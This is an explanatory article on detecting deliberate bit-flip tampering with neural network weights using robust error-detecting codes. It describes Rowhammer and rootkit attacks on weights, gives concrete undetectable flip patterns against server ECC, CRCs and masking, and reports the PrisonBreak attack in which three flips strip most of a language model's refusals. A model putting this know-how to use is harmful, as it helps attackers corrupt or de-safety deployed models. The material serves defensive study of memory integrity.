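# Detecting deliberate tampering with stored neural network weights using robust codes

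## What is stored, who might change it, and what does an error-detecting code do?

An error-detecting code adds a few extra bits to stored data so that a later check can detect changes. The codes in everyday memory chips and network links are guaranteed to catch the accidental errors that hardware tends to produce, such as a single flipped bit. Robust codes are designed for errors that somebody chooses deliberately, and they limit how often even a carefully chosen change can go undetected.

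The stored data are the weights of a neural network, the numbers that training adjusts and that the network then uses to turn an input into an output. A large language model has billions of them. They stay unchanged in memory while the model runs, and every answer depends on them. Experiments since 2019 have shown that flipping a few well-chosen bits can wreck a model or steer its output. Whether a robust code would catch such tampering depends partly on mathematics and partly on how memory represents a weight and who can access it.

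### How memory represents a weight

Training normally produces weights as 16-bit or 32-bit floating-point numbers. To save memory and energy, engineers often quantize them before deployment, replacing each weight w with a small integer v and keeping one scale factor Δ for a whole layer or channel, so that w ≈ vΔ. With 8 bits, the integer runs from −128 to 127. A common choice of Δ is the largest absolute weight in the layer or channel divided by 127. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, use this choice in their weight-protection scheme.

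Memory holds v in two's complement, the standard binary format for signed integers. If the bits are b₇ down to b₀, they stand for

v = −128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + 32·b₅ + 16·b₄ + 8·b₃ + 4·b₂ + 2·b₁ + b₀.

Each bit counts for twice the one below it, and the top bit counts negatively, so it doubles as the sign. Take a layer whose largest weight is 0.635. Then Δ = 0.005, and a weight of 0.215 becomes v = 43, or 00101011 in memory. A single flip does the following to it:

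| Flipped bit | Memory then holds | v | Weight | Change in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 00101011 | 43 | 0.215 | 0 |
| b₀ (lowest) | 00101010 | 42 | 0.210 | −1 |
| b₃ | 00100011 | 35 | 0.175 | −8 |
| b₆ | 01101011 | 107 | 0.535 | +64 |
| b₇ (top) | 10101011 | −85 | −0.425 | −128 |

Flipping the lowest bit changes a weight by one step, not much more than the rounding error from quantization, while flipping the top bit changes it by 128 steps, half the entire range, however small the weight is. Trained weights tend to cluster near zero, so a top-bit flip usually turns a small weight into a large one. For example, a weight with v = 2 becomes −126, which is about the same magnitude as the largest weight in its group.

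The number of flipped bits is therefore a poor guide to how much a weight's value changes. *DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024) gives examples with 4-bit weights. One flip turns 5 (0101) into −3 (1101), whereas going from −7 (1001) to −6 (1010) takes two.

A 16-bit floating-point weight has one sign bit, five exponent bits that set its scale and ten mantissa bits that set its digits. Flipping the sign bit turns a weight θ into −θ, a change of 2|θ|, which matters much more for a large weight than for a small one. Flipping the top exponent bit of an ordinary weight below 1 in size multiplies it by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, a far larger factor than any change to a nonzero 8-bit integer can produce.

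### How bits come to flip

Some bit flips are accidental, and Rahaman and colleagues list low supply voltage, ageing and radiation among the causes. Rowhammer is the best-known way to flip bits on purpose. When a program activates one row of a DRAM chip often enough in a short time, charge leaks from cells in neighbouring rows and some of their bits change, even though the program has no permission to write to them. Attackers who can reach the hardware can also inject faults by lowering its voltage or aiming a laser at it. *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) mentions both methods alongside Rowhammer.

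An attacker can also change stored weights without causing a physical fault. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) lists rootkits (malicious software running with the operating system's own privileges), compromised firmware, and peripherals that read and write main memory directly. Each lets an attacker change a weight the way any program changes a variable.

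A "bit-flip attack" is any attack that changes a few chosen bits of a model's stored weights, by whatever means, to damage or redirect the model's behaviour.

### What a few chosen flips do

*Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) gave this attack its name and tested it on ResNet-18, an image classifier whose 8-bit weights take up about 93 million bits. The search ranks bits by how steeply the model's error would rise if each one changed, tries the highest-ranked bits layer by layer, keeps the most harmful and repeats. Thirteen flips reduced the model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, from 69.8% to 0.1%, which is what random guessing would score across ImageNet's thousand categories.

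That search needs sample images and many runs of the model. Six years later, Galil and colleagues showed an attack that needs neither. It flips the sign bits of the largest weights in the first few layers. In a trained network the slope of the loss is close to zero, so changing one weight θᵢ by δ raises the loss by roughly ½Hᵢᵢδ², where Hᵢᵢ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. Flipping the weight's sign makes δ = −2θᵢ, so the loss rises by roughly 2Hᵢᵢθᵢ². If the curvature is similar across a layer, the largest weights are the best targets, and anyone who can read the weights can find them by sorting.

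Two sign flips reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, by 99.8%. With ten flips, 43 of the 48 ImageNet models that Galil and colleagues tested lost more than 60% of their accuracy, and larger models were not clearly safer. Their set-up assumes 32-bit floating-point weights, but they also compare attacks on 8-bit versions. In that comparison, a variant that runs the model once on random input reduced ResNet-50's accuracy by 99.4% with a single flip.

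Language models are no more robust. Galil and colleagues flipped two sign bits in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model with 30 billion parameters, and its score on 50 competition mathematics problems fell from 78% to 0%. Fifty problems is a small sample, but that can hardly explain a drop to zero, and the model's output was one sentence repeated over and over. The two flipped bits were in two different "experts", the sub-networks that make up part of the model. The model failed even though it routes each token (a word or piece of a word) through only a few of its many experts, which might be expected to leave most tokens unaffected. Galil and colleagues suspect that the corrupted values spread to later tokens through the model's attention layers.

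An attack called AttentionBreaker reached a similar result with three flips. *SilentStriker* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports that it lowered LLaMA-3-8B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice examination, from 67% to 0%. *BitFlipScope* (2025) gives the same number of flips for the 8-bit Instruct version of the model. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so a score of zero means the model had stopped producing usable answers. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 12.6 to about 470,000.

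An operator would notice a model that produces gibberish, so Xu and colleagues looked for bit flips that make the answers wrong while leaving the prose fluent. Their search lowers the probability of the words that carry an answer's content and penalizes any rise in perplexity. Fifty flips cut the accuracy of an 8-bit LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 65.7% to 7.6%, while a fluency score assigned by another language model fell only from 66.0 to 61.1. Rahaman and colleagues ran the same attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured a smaller fall on MMLU, from 70.0% to 37.0%. Watching the output for nonsense would not reveal this damage, but checking the bits might.

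*SBFA* (2025) reports near-zero accuracy in several language models after a single bit flip, the lowest count so far. *TFL* (2026) lists members of the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families among these models. The *SBFA* result is for the most damaging bit that a search can find. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) compares several ways of choosing the bit and finds that the loss of accuracy varies a good deal with the method and the model.

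Some attackers want to cause a particular behaviour and leave the rest of the model working. T-BFA, the targeted version of the 2019 attack, tries to make a network assign inputs to a class the attacker chooses. Rahaman and colleagues measured success rates of 93% to 98% on unprotected networks. PrisonBreak targets the safety training of language models. Xu and colleagues report that three bit flips in LLaMA-2-7B cut its refusals of harmful requests by 86%, while the model kept 98% of its accuracy on harmless tasks.

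### The same flips at random

A special code is needed because the damage depends on which thirteen bits are flipped. When Rakin and colleagues flipped 100 random bits in ResNet-18, its accuracy fell by less than 1%. In the comparison below, the language-model figures come from Galil and colleagues, who confined both kinds of sign flip to the first five blocks of each model.

| Model | Untouched | After chosen flips | After random flips |
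|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 0.1% (13 flips) | loss under 1% (100 flips) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78% | 0% (2 flips) | 70% (27 flips) |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | about 4% (28 flips) | 80% (100 flips) |
| Nemotron Nano 8B | 94% | 0% (17 flips) | 92% (100 flips) |

In every row, the random flips outnumber the chosen ones but do much less harm. For many image models, Galil and colleagues could flip up to 100,000 random sign bits without a consistent loss of accuracy. Yan and colleagues report that fewer than 0.01% of bits are vulnerable. If that figure holds for a given model, 100 random flips have at most about a 1% chance of hitting a vulnerable bit.

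Random faults are harmless in quantized weights, signs and mantissas, but not in floating-point exponents. When Galil and colleagues flipped exponent bits instead of sign bits, a single random flip was enough to bring Qwen3-30B-A3B down to 6%. Such a flip can multiply a weight by tens of thousands, and a weight enlarged that much does damage almost anywhere in the network. An ordinary memory code is therefore useful for exponents even without an attacker.

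### From simulation to real memory

Most of these figures come from simulations. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) separates research on bit-flip attacks into software experiments, which assume attackers can flip any bit they choose, and physical experiments, which are limited to the bits that can be flipped in the actual memory. The 2019 attack was simulated. In 2020, DeepHammer used Rowhammer to flip real bits in a computer's main memory. In Galil and colleagues' comparison, it needed 23 flips for ResNet-50 and two for MobileNet-V2, a compact classifier for phones.

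Models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), though, and for years nobody had shown that Rowhammer works on them. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated it in *GPUHammer* on an NVIDIA A6000 workstation card with error correction switched off. They found eight weak cells in the four memory banks they tested. They then used four of the cells against five image classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights, tried 50 placements of each model in memory and recorded the worst result.

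Two of the cells lined up with the top exponent bit, and one flip there reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08% or 0.02%, depending on the cell. The other two lined up with mantissa bits, where the same physical event changed no model's accuracy by as much as 0.1 percentage points. With one of the harmful cells, the attack needed only eight of the 50 placements, on average, to destroy more than 99% of a model's accuracy.

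The same team found only eight weak cells, and none on an RTX 3080 or an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre card with a different type of memory. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports far more, between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards. On the A6000, the rate rose from about 16 per gigabyte to about 114,000, or roughly one bit in 75,000. The attacker still has to get the right weight onto a weak cell, but now has about 7,000 times as many cells to choose from. All four cards use the same kind of memory, so the A100 result still holds for now.

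### Codewords, check bits and syndromes

An error-detecting code adds r check bits to k data bits, computing them from the data by a fixed rule. All n = k + r bits are stored together. An n-bit string is valid, and is called a codeword, only if its check bits agree with its data. Most strings are not codewords. When the hardware reads the string back, it recomputes the check bits from the data, and any mismatch with the stored check bits proves that something has changed.

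Take the 4-bit weight 5, which memory holds as 0101. Call its bits d₁d₂d₃d₄ and add three check bits:

p₁ = d₁ ⊕ d₂ ⊕ d₄
p₂ = d₁ ⊕ d₃ ⊕ d₄
p₃ = d₂ ⊕ d₃ ⊕ d₄

The sign ⊕ means addition without carrying, so the result is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. Here p₁ = 0 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 1 = 0, and likewise p₂ = 1 and p₃ = 0, so the codeword is c = 0101010. Of the 128 strings of seven bits, only 16 are codewords, one for each possible weight.

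Each rule can be rewritten as a parity-check equation. The first becomes d₁ ⊕ d₂ ⊕ d₄ ⊕ p₁ = 0. The syndrome consists of the values of the three left-hand sides, computed from the bits now in memory. It is 000 for a codeword.

If the top data bit flips, the weight becomes −3. The error pattern e, which marks the flipped positions, is then 1000000, and memory holds c ⊕ e = 1101010. The three left-hand sides come out as 1, 1 and 0. The syndrome 110 is not zero, so the error is detected. Only d₁ appears in the first two equations and not in the third, so if exactly one bit flipped, it was d₁, and the hardware can correct the error by flipping it back.

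The number of flips a code can detect or correct depends on the Hamming distance between its codewords, which is the number of positions in which they differ. Any two codewords of this small Hamming code differ in at least three positions, so one or two flips can never turn one codeword into another, and the check always detects them. Correction handles fewer flips because it assumes that the nearest codeword is the original. Suppose d₁ and d₂ both flip. The syndrome is then 011, which indicates an error in d₃, so the hardware flips d₃ even though it was correct. The result is 1011010, a valid codeword for the weight −5.

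A code in which any two codewords differ in at least d bits detects every pattern of up to d − 1 bit flips. If the hardware uses the code to correct errors instead, it can repair up to (d − 1)/2 flips, rounded down.

Computer memory commonly uses a distance-four code called SEC-DED (single-error correction, double-error detection), which corrects any single flipped bit in a word and detects any two. The NVIDIA cards in the Rowhammer experiments offer it as an option and appear to store two bytes of check bits for every 32 bytes of data. The code is not guaranteed to correct or detect three or more flips in one word, and Lin and colleagues' 2026 attack exploits this, among other weaknesses.

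Detecting tampering with weights matters more than correcting it. Weights do not change while a model is in service, so a machine that detects a corrupted word can replace it with a clean copy from elsewhere. Trying to correct the word may instead complete the attacker's change, as in the example of −5.

### Four questions about the attacker

The guarantees so far depend only on the number of bit flips, regardless of who caused them. Whether a code detects a deliberate change depends on what the attacker knows and can do, and four separate questions cover most of that.

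A prudent defender assumes that the attacker knows the code, because the rule for computing check bits is in a chip's design or in published software and is the same on every machine. Yan and colleagues make the usual assumption that the attacker knows in detail how the defence works and lacks only the random numbers that the defender draws while the model is running.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Xu and colleagues and Velčický and colleagues both assume that the attacker knows the whole model, as does most of this literature. Partial knowledge can be enough. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* covers vision-language models, which combine image input with an existing language model. A search picked bits in the original language model, and flipping the bits at the same positions in the combined model reduced its accuracy by at least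 half in the configurations tested. A company that fine-tunes a public model in private should probably not count its weights as secret.

An attacker can know the published model without knowing what a particular chip holds, if the memory also contains something that was never published, such as random bits mixed into the encoding. A rootkit or a malicious peripheral can read the memory directly. A Rowhammer attacker mostly cannot, but in the GPUHammer experiments the odds of a flip depended on the data stored around the weak cell, and Lin and colleagues note that this could leak the values of nearby bits.

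An attacker can tamper with memory by adding errors or by overwriting. Additive tampering changes the stored value c to c ⊕ e, where e is an error pattern whose choice does not depend on c. Overwriting replaces c with a value the attacker chooses. Rowhammer is close to additive, but each weak cell tends to flip in one direction. Of the eight cells in the GPUHammer experiments, six flipped from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0. A cell that can only flip from 0 to 1 leaves a stored 1 unchanged, so the resulting error depends on the data. An attacker who knows the weights can account for this in advance.

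The answers tend to come in bundles:

| Source of the change | Knows the code | Knows the weights | Reads the memory | Adds or overwrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation, ageing | no | no | no | adds, at random |
| Rowhammer, open-weight model | yes | yes | barely | adds, nearly |
| Rowhammer, privately fine-tuned model | yes | roughly | barely | adds, nearly |
| Rootkit or malicious peripheral | yes | yes | yes | overwrites |

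A white-box attacker usually means someone who knows the model's architecture, weights and protection scheme, and lacks only the secret key, if there is one. This definition answers the first two questions but not the other two.

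## Why do codes made for random faults miss deliberate changes?

An attacker only needs to know an ordinary memory code to get past it. Parity, Hamming, BCH and SEC-DED codes are all linear, which means that the bitwise sum of two codewords is always another codeword. Linearity keeps the checks simple, because a chip can compute every check bit with a few layers of XOR gates. It also leaves a large, fixed set of error patterns that the check can never detect, and anyone who knows the code's rules can list them.

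### Which errors a linear code misses

Write the parity-check equations as a matrix H, with one row per equation and one column per stored bit. The syndrome of a string x is Hx, with XOR in place of addition, and x is a codeword exactly when Hx = 0. Suppose memory held the codeword c and an error pattern e has since flipped some of its bits. The next check computes

H(c ⊕ e) = Hc ⊕ He = 0 ⊕ He = He.

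The stored data no longer appear in the calculation, so the check passes exactly when He = 0, which means the error e is itself a codeword. Karpovsky concludes in *Robust Codes (Weak Attacks)*, a lecture on secure hardware, that an attacker can use any valid codeword as the error. Keeping the weights secret doesn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need to know them.

A code with k data bits has 2ᵏ codewords. One is the all-zero string, which flips nothing, so the other 2ᵏ − 1 are patterns of bit flips that change the memory and are never detected. An attacker can list them by setting one data bit to 1 and the rest to 0, computing the check bits, and repeating this for each data bit. XORing these k codewords in every combination gives all the others. For the seven-bit Hamming code in the previous section, the four starting codewords are 1000110, 0100101, 0010011 and 0001111.

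In that section, flipping the top data bit of the weight 5 gave the syndrome 110, so the check detected the change. The pattern 1000110 flips the same data bit and the first two check bits as well. It turns 0101010 into 1101100, the correct codeword for −3, and the check passes. The same three flips reverse the top bit of any other weight stored under this code, also undetected. In general, every change to the data has exactly one undetectable pattern that produces it, and the code determines which check bits that pattern flips.

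A random error is much less likely to get through. If all 2ⁿ error patterns are equally probable, the chance that one is a codeword is 2ᵏ/2ⁿ, or 2⁻ʳ. With 32 check bits, that is about one in 4.3 billion. This probability doesn't apply to an attacker, who does not choose patterns at random.

The attacker's remaining obstacle is the code's minimum distance d, since an undetectable pattern has to flip at least d bits. Someone using Rowhammer must find that many weak cells in the right positions within one word, whereas a rootkit can write the bits directly. *Exploiting Correcting Codes* (Cojocar, Razavi and colleagues, 2019) points out that the designers of today's memory codes aimed at the faults of DRAM under normal conditions "rather than adversarial cases".

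### Three and four flips in a 72-bit word

The classic layout for server memory stores eight check bits with every 64 data bits, usually using a SEC-DED code. Each column of the parity-check matrix H is the syndrome of a single flip in that position, and the syndrome of several flips is the XOR of their columns. In the standard constructions, an odd number of flips never gives the same syndrome as an even number, so the decoder can distinguish one flip from two.

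Eight check bits allow 256 syndromes:

| Syndrome | Number | What the decoder does | Share of uniformly random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero | 1 | accepts the word | 0.4% |
| matches a single flip | 72 | flips that bit and carries on | 28.1% |
| any other | 183 | reports an uncorrectable error | 71.5% |

Each of the 256 syndromes results from the same number of error patterns, 2⁶⁴, so the share of random patterns that the decoder accepts or "repairs" equals the share of syndromes it treats that way. In correcting mode, this is 73 of 256, or about 28.5%. Hardware that only detected errors would accept 0.4%. Only one of the 2⁶⁴ patterns that lead to each repair is the single flip that the repair corrects, and all the others leave wrong data in a word that now passes the check.

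Uniformly random patterns flip about 36 bits out of 72, which few real faults do. With one or two flips the code works as advertised. Trouble starts at three, and a real example shows how. Cojocar and colleagues recovered the code in an Intel Xeon processor of the Haswell generation and published the eight-bit column for each data bit. Four of the columns are:

- data bit 1: 01000011
- data bit 5: 01010001
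- data bit 8: 00011111
- data bit 28: 00001101

Their XOR is zero, so anyone who flips these four bits passes the check, whatever the word contains.

If the attacker flips only bits 1, 5 and 8, the syndrome is 00001101, the same as for a single flip in bit 28. A decoder that corrects single flips will therefore flip bit 28, which was correct, and complete the attacker's four-bit pattern. The machine records a routine correction, even though four bits are now wrong.

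Of the roughly 1.03 million possible four-flip patterns across this code's 72 columns, 8,408 (0.8%) go undetected, so four flips in random places would usually trigger an alarm. Three flips in random places defeat the code more often. Flipping any three of the four bits in an undetectable pattern causes a false repair, so 33,632 of the 59,640 possible three-flip patterns (56%) cause one.

An attacker can also easily target a particular bit. In the Haswell code, 56 of the 64 data columns contain exactly three ones, so flipping one of those data bits and the three corresponding check bits produces an undetectable pattern. If the data bit is a weight's sign bit, these four flips reverse the sign without changing any other weight in the word. If the decoder corrects errors, any three of the four flips are enough, because the decoder makes the fourth.

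### CRCs and sums

A cyclic redundancy check (CRC), the usual checksum for files and network packets, treats the data as a long polynomial with coefficients 0 and 1. It divides that polynomial by a fixed one and stores the remainder. Remainders add in the same way as the polynomials, so

crc(x ⊕ d) = crc(x) ⊕ crc(d).

The common 32-bit version, CRC-32, starts from a nonzero value and inverts the result. Both steps only add a constant, which cancels when two CRCs of equal-length data are compared. Anyone who knows which bits they are flipping can therefore work out how the stored CRC has to change, without knowing the original data.

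An attacker who cannot overwrite the stored CRC can still change the weights in a way that leaves the CRC the same. Flipping any given bit of the data XORs a fixed 32-bit pattern into the CRC. Among any 33 such patterns, some must XOR to zero, because 33 vectors of 32 bits cannot all be linearly independent. Flipping the corresponding bits together therefore leaves the CRC unchanged. To hide the flip of a sign bit, an attacker can also flip the lowest bits of some other weights. Finding a suitable set usually takes no more than a few dozen candidate weights and the solution of 32 linear equations. Each of these extra flips moves its weight by one step, which hardly affects the model. A rootkit could make all the required changes, but a Rowhammer attacker would struggle to produce so many exact flips.

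Some checks add up the data as ordinary numbers and store the total. Carries make this sum nonlinear under XOR, but it is still linear under ordinary addition, so changes that add up to zero go unnoticed. If the check keeps only the lowest eight bits of a sum of 8-bit weights, it also misses every change that flips the top bit in each of any two weights, because the total changes by −256, 0 or 256 and the lowest eight bits stay the same.

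A wider total makes tampering somewhat easier to detect, because flipping the top bits of two weights cancels out only if one weight was negative and the other was not. An attacker who knows the weights can choose such a pair, but without that knowledge has roughly an even chance of picking one. Unlike in a linear code, whether the change is detected depends on the stored data, and robust codes deliberately use that dependence.

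### Why a secret mask does not help

An obvious remedy is to add a secret. Before storing the codeword c, the hardware could XOR it with a random mask z that the attacker does not know. Memory then holds c ⊕ z, which looks like noise. The attacker adds e anyway, and on the next read the hardware removes the mask:

((c ⊕ z) ⊕ e) ⊕ z = c ⊕ e.

The check receives the same word with or without the mask z, so the change e passes if it is a codeword. This holds even if z is perfectly random and the hardware never uses it twice. Masking the data before encoding does not help either, because memory then holds the codeword for the masked data, and e turns it into another codeword. In both cases the mask hides the weights from someone reading the memory but does not stop them from being changed.

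Wi-Fi had this problem on a large scale. Its first security standard, Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), came out in 1997. The lecture slides *WEP security* describe how the sender computed a CRC-32 over each packet, then encrypted the packet and the CRC together with a shared key. The receiver decrypted both and accepted the packet if the CRC matched. Encrypting the CRC seems to prevent anyone without the key from forging it.

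WEP encrypted with RC4, a stream cipher that XORs the data with a key-dependent string of bits, z. For a message m, the transmitted packet was a masked linear codeword, (m, crc(m)) ⊕ z. To change the message by d, an attacker XORed (d, crc(d)) onto the packet in transit. Because the CRC is linear, the receiver decrypted m ⊕ d with a matching CRC. The attacker needed to know only which bit positions to change, not the key or the message. In *Intercepting Mobile Communications*, Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner disclosed a series of attacks on WEP in early 2001 and traced the flaws to misapplied cryptography.

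Many memory controllers also mask codewords, though for electrical reasons. Long runs of identical bits disturb the voltage on the memory bus, so the controller XORs a pseudorandom string onto whatever it writes. In *ECC.fail*, Kamadan, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that Intel servers apply this scrambling after encoding. Their machine used 2,048 strings, which were the same after a restart and on other machines.

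Secret strings would not have made the code better at detecting errors. They might have made Rowhammer less reliable, because an attacker who does not know the strings cannot tell whether a weak cell holds the value from which it can flip. With four such cells, the chance that all four can flip is one in 16, which slows the attacker down.

### Attacks on memory with error correction

For some years after Rowhammer was discovered in 2014, many people expected that attackers could use it to crash a machine with error-correcting memory (ECC), but not to take it over. Cojocar and colleagues tested this on AMD and Intel systems with DDR3, by then an older generation of memory. The manufacturers had not published their error-correcting codes, so the team worked them out by shorting memory pins with syringe needles and by chilling memory modules and moving them to another computer.

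An attacker also has to find several weak cells in one word without crashing the machine. Reading a word takes measurably longer when the hardware has to correct it, so a user without special privileges can detect a corrected flip. A weak cell flips only when the cells above and below it hold the opposite value, so the attacker can control which cells flip by choosing the data in the neighbouring rows. This lets the attacker test cells one at a time, while the hardware corrects each flip, and then trigger a chosen combination all at once.

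The team used this method to reproduce three known Rowhammer attacks on the Intel system, changing page tables (the records that determine which memory a program may use), RSA keys, and the code of a program that grants administrator rights. However, only one of the four manufacturers whose modules they bought had produced a module with enough weak cells to corrupt data on both systems. The Intel machine also did not crash on uncorrectable errors by default, so the attacks needed only two bit flips instead of the four that a properly configured machine would have required.

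DDR4 servers use a much longer code. Kamadan and colleagues recorded the signals on the memory bus of an Intel server and found 64 check bits for every 512 data bits. A uniformly random pattern would go undetected with probability 2⁻⁶⁴. Yet the minimum distance is still four, and the team listed 1,186 four-flip patterns that the check cannot detect. Using eight times as many check bits makes random patterns far less likely to pass but does not increase the number of flips an attacker needs.

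Error correction makes the attacker's job even easier. The Intel code can repair any number of wrong bits as long as they are all in one memory chip, so that a server can survive a chip failure. In 275 of the 1,186 patterns, two of the four flipped bits are in one chip and the other two are in two other chips, one in each. If the attacker flips only the two bits in those other chips, the decoder treats this as a failure of the first chip and flips two correct bits there, which completes the pattern. The modules tested had fewer than one complete four-flip pattern per gigabyte, but most had several thousand of the two-flip kind.

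The attack ran with the server in its default settings. In ten runs on an idle server, the attack took about two and a half hours on average to produce a lasting bit flip, and the server never crashed. When the server was also running a benchmark program, the average rose to about ten hours, and five of the ten runs ended in a crash. The team then altered an RSA public key in memory, and the server accepted signatures that the real key's owner had never made.

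DDR5 modules contain an additional code inside each memory chip. In September 2025, a team from ETH Zürich and Google announced Phoenix, a Rowhammer attack on DDR5 chips from SK Hynix. According to The Hacker News' *Phoenix RowHammer Attack Bypasses Advanced DDR5 Memory Protections in 109 Seconds* (2025), the researchers said they had proved that the on-die code does not stop Rowhammer.

NVIDIA recommends switching on ECC as the main defence against Rowhammer on its graphics processors. In 2026, Lin and colleagues tested that advice on an A6000. In four memory banks they caused 94 errors that the hardware detected but could not correct, and one that it miscorrected without detecting the mistake. In that case three bits had flipped, but the decoder treated them as a single error and flipped a fourth bit, whose position depended only on the positions of the other three.

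An attacker can use the detected errors too. After a detected error, the driver takes about ten milliseconds to stop the running programs, and in that time they can still read and use the corrupted data. Lin and colleagues used both kinds of error to take over the computer that hosted the card, although the attack with detected errors worked only where a hardware barrier between the card and main memory was off. They also tried cards with high-bandwidth memory, which the A100 uses, and newer workstation cards, and saw no bit flips on either.

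NVIDIA does not publish its error-correcting code, but Lin and colleagues infer from the error patterns that eight check bits protect each 16 bytes (128 bits) of data. A true SEC-DED code with eight check bits can protect at most 120 data bits, because only 128 syndromes can identify single flips without colliding with those of double flips, and the check bits themselves use eight. Either the layout is different or some double flips go undetected. Lin and colleagues observed the silent three-flip error directly, so that finding does not depend on which explanation is correct.

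### What error correction still costs an attacker

ECC does make these attacks much slower. Cojocar and colleagues needed between four hours and eight weeks to find 265 usable flip patterns, depending on how directly they could observe errors. They estimate that finding the same number without ECC would take at most a minute. On the A6000, Lin and colleagues needed about four days of preparation with ECC on, while the whole attack took roughly a minute with it off.

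Failed attempts are also visible. An attacker flipping bits blindly on an A6000 will mostly crash the card, because there are 94 detected errors for each silent one. For someone running a language model, a crash is much better than undetected wrong answers, but it still does harm. Lin and colleagues could crash the card about once an hour, and with up to 20 minutes to recover each time, a cloud server would be unavailable for nearly a quarter of the day.

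*Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) notes that the search for weak cells itself triggers errors that the hardware detects and Linux logs. Kamadan and colleagues' server recorded corrected errors during the attack. An operator who watches those logs has a decent chance of noticing signs of an attack. However, the NVIDIA card's counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and any user can read it, so the attacker can use it to find weak cells. An attacker who has the machine to themselves for a few days can also finish the search before the victim's data arrive.

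With ECC switched on, the three teams attacked page tables, keys and program code rather than model weights. Weights may well be an easier target because they have no reserved bits. Only about 6% of Cojocar and colleagues' bit-flip patterns were usable against page tables, because the others would have flipped reserved bits and crashed the machine. If a 64-bit word holds four 16-bit floating-point weights, four randomly placed data flips will hit at least one top exponent bit about 23% of the time, and the attacker can tolerate the other flips wherever they land.

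An attacker who successfully attacks the page tables can write to the card's memory like any privileged program. The memory controller computes new check bits for whatever the attacker writes, so every later check passes.

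## What does a robust code guarantee, and how is one built?

An attacker can change data protected by a linear code without being detected, even without knowing the data, because the check-bit flips that hide a given change depend only on the code. A robust code computes its check bits with a nonlinear function, so the flips that would hide a change also depend on the stored data. An attacker who does not know the data has to guess the flips, and the code guarantees a limit on how often that guess can be right.

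The limit applies only to additive tampering. Someone who can overwrite a whole word can simply write a different codeword.

### The masking probability

Take a code C with M codewords. An error pattern e turns the codeword c into c ⊕ e, and the check misses the change if c ⊕ e is also in C. The masking probability Q(e) is the share of codewords for which this happens:

Q(e) = (number of codewords c for which c ⊕ e is also a codeword) / M.

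An attacker who knows the code will pick the pattern with the highest Q(e), so Taubin and Karpovsky (2004), in *New Class of Nonlinear Systematic Error Detecting Codes*, look for codes that make the largest Q(e) as small as possible. This maximum share of codewords is also the attacker's chance of success if all codewords are equally likely and the attacker does not know which one is in memory. Gay, Karp and colleagues (2020), in *Error control scheme for malicious and natural faults in cryptographic modules*, give a more general definition that weights each codeword by its probability.

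The patterns with Q(e) = 1, which the check misses for every codeword, form the code's detection kernel. The kernel always contains the zero pattern, which changes nothing. A linear code's kernel is the whole code, with 2ᵏ patterns, a robust code's kernel contains only the zero pattern, and a partially robust code's kernel is between these in size. A code that misses some pattern for 99% of codewords can still count as robust, so the strength of the guarantee depends on how far the largest Q(e) for a nonzero pattern is below 1.

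A lecture by Karpovsky illustrates the difference with two codes that each add one check bit to two data bits. Even parity stores d₁ ⊕ d₂, so its codewords are 000, 011, 101 and 110. The robust parity code stores the product d₁·d₂, so its codewords are 000, 010, 100 and 111.

Suppose an attacker flips the last two bits, so that e = 011. Under even parity, the four codewords become 011, 000, 110 and 101, which are all valid, and the check never notices. Under robust parity, 000 becomes 011 and 010 becomes 001, neither of which is valid, while 100 and 111 turn into each other. The check misses the error half the time. Here are all seven nonzero patterns:

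| Error pattern | Q(e), even parity | Q(e), robust parity |
|---|---|---|
| 001 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 100 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 011 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 110 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 111 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Sum | 3 | 3 |

The robust code has some chance of detecting any error pattern. In exchange, it misses half of all single-bit flips in the data, which a parity check always detects.

### Why the total never changes

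The two columns have the same sum because the total depends only on the number of codewords. Choose two different codewords c and c′, in order, which is possible in M(M − 1) ways. Exactly one error pattern, c ⊕ c′, turns the first into the second. For any nonzero pattern e, the number of pairs it connects is the number of codewords that it turns into other codewords, or M·Q(e). Adding this up over all nonzero patterns counts every pair once, so

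Σ M·Q(e) = M(M − 1), and therefore Σ Q(e) = M − 1.

With k data bits and r check bits, M is 2ᵏ and there are 2ⁿ − 1 nonzero patterns. The average Q(e) is (2ᵏ − 1)/(2ⁿ − 1), slightly less than 2⁻ʳ, for every code of that size. A robust code is therefore no better than a linear one against uniformly random errors. A linear code misses only 2ᵏ − 1 patterns and always detects the rest, whereas a robust code spreads its misses over many more patterns. Kulikowski, Karpovsky and Taubin (2007), in *Robust codes and robust, fault-tolerant architectures of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, describe the result as uniform coverage that does not depend on assumptions about which errors an attacker will inject.

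The same count shows how good a robust code can be. A systematic code stores the data unchanged next to the check bits. If an error flips only check bits, the check always detects it, because the data still call for the old check bits. That leaves 2ⁿ − 2ʳ patterns that touch the data. They share the total of 2ᵏ − 1, so their average is

(2ᵏ − 1)/(2ⁿ − 2ʳ) = 2⁻ʳ.

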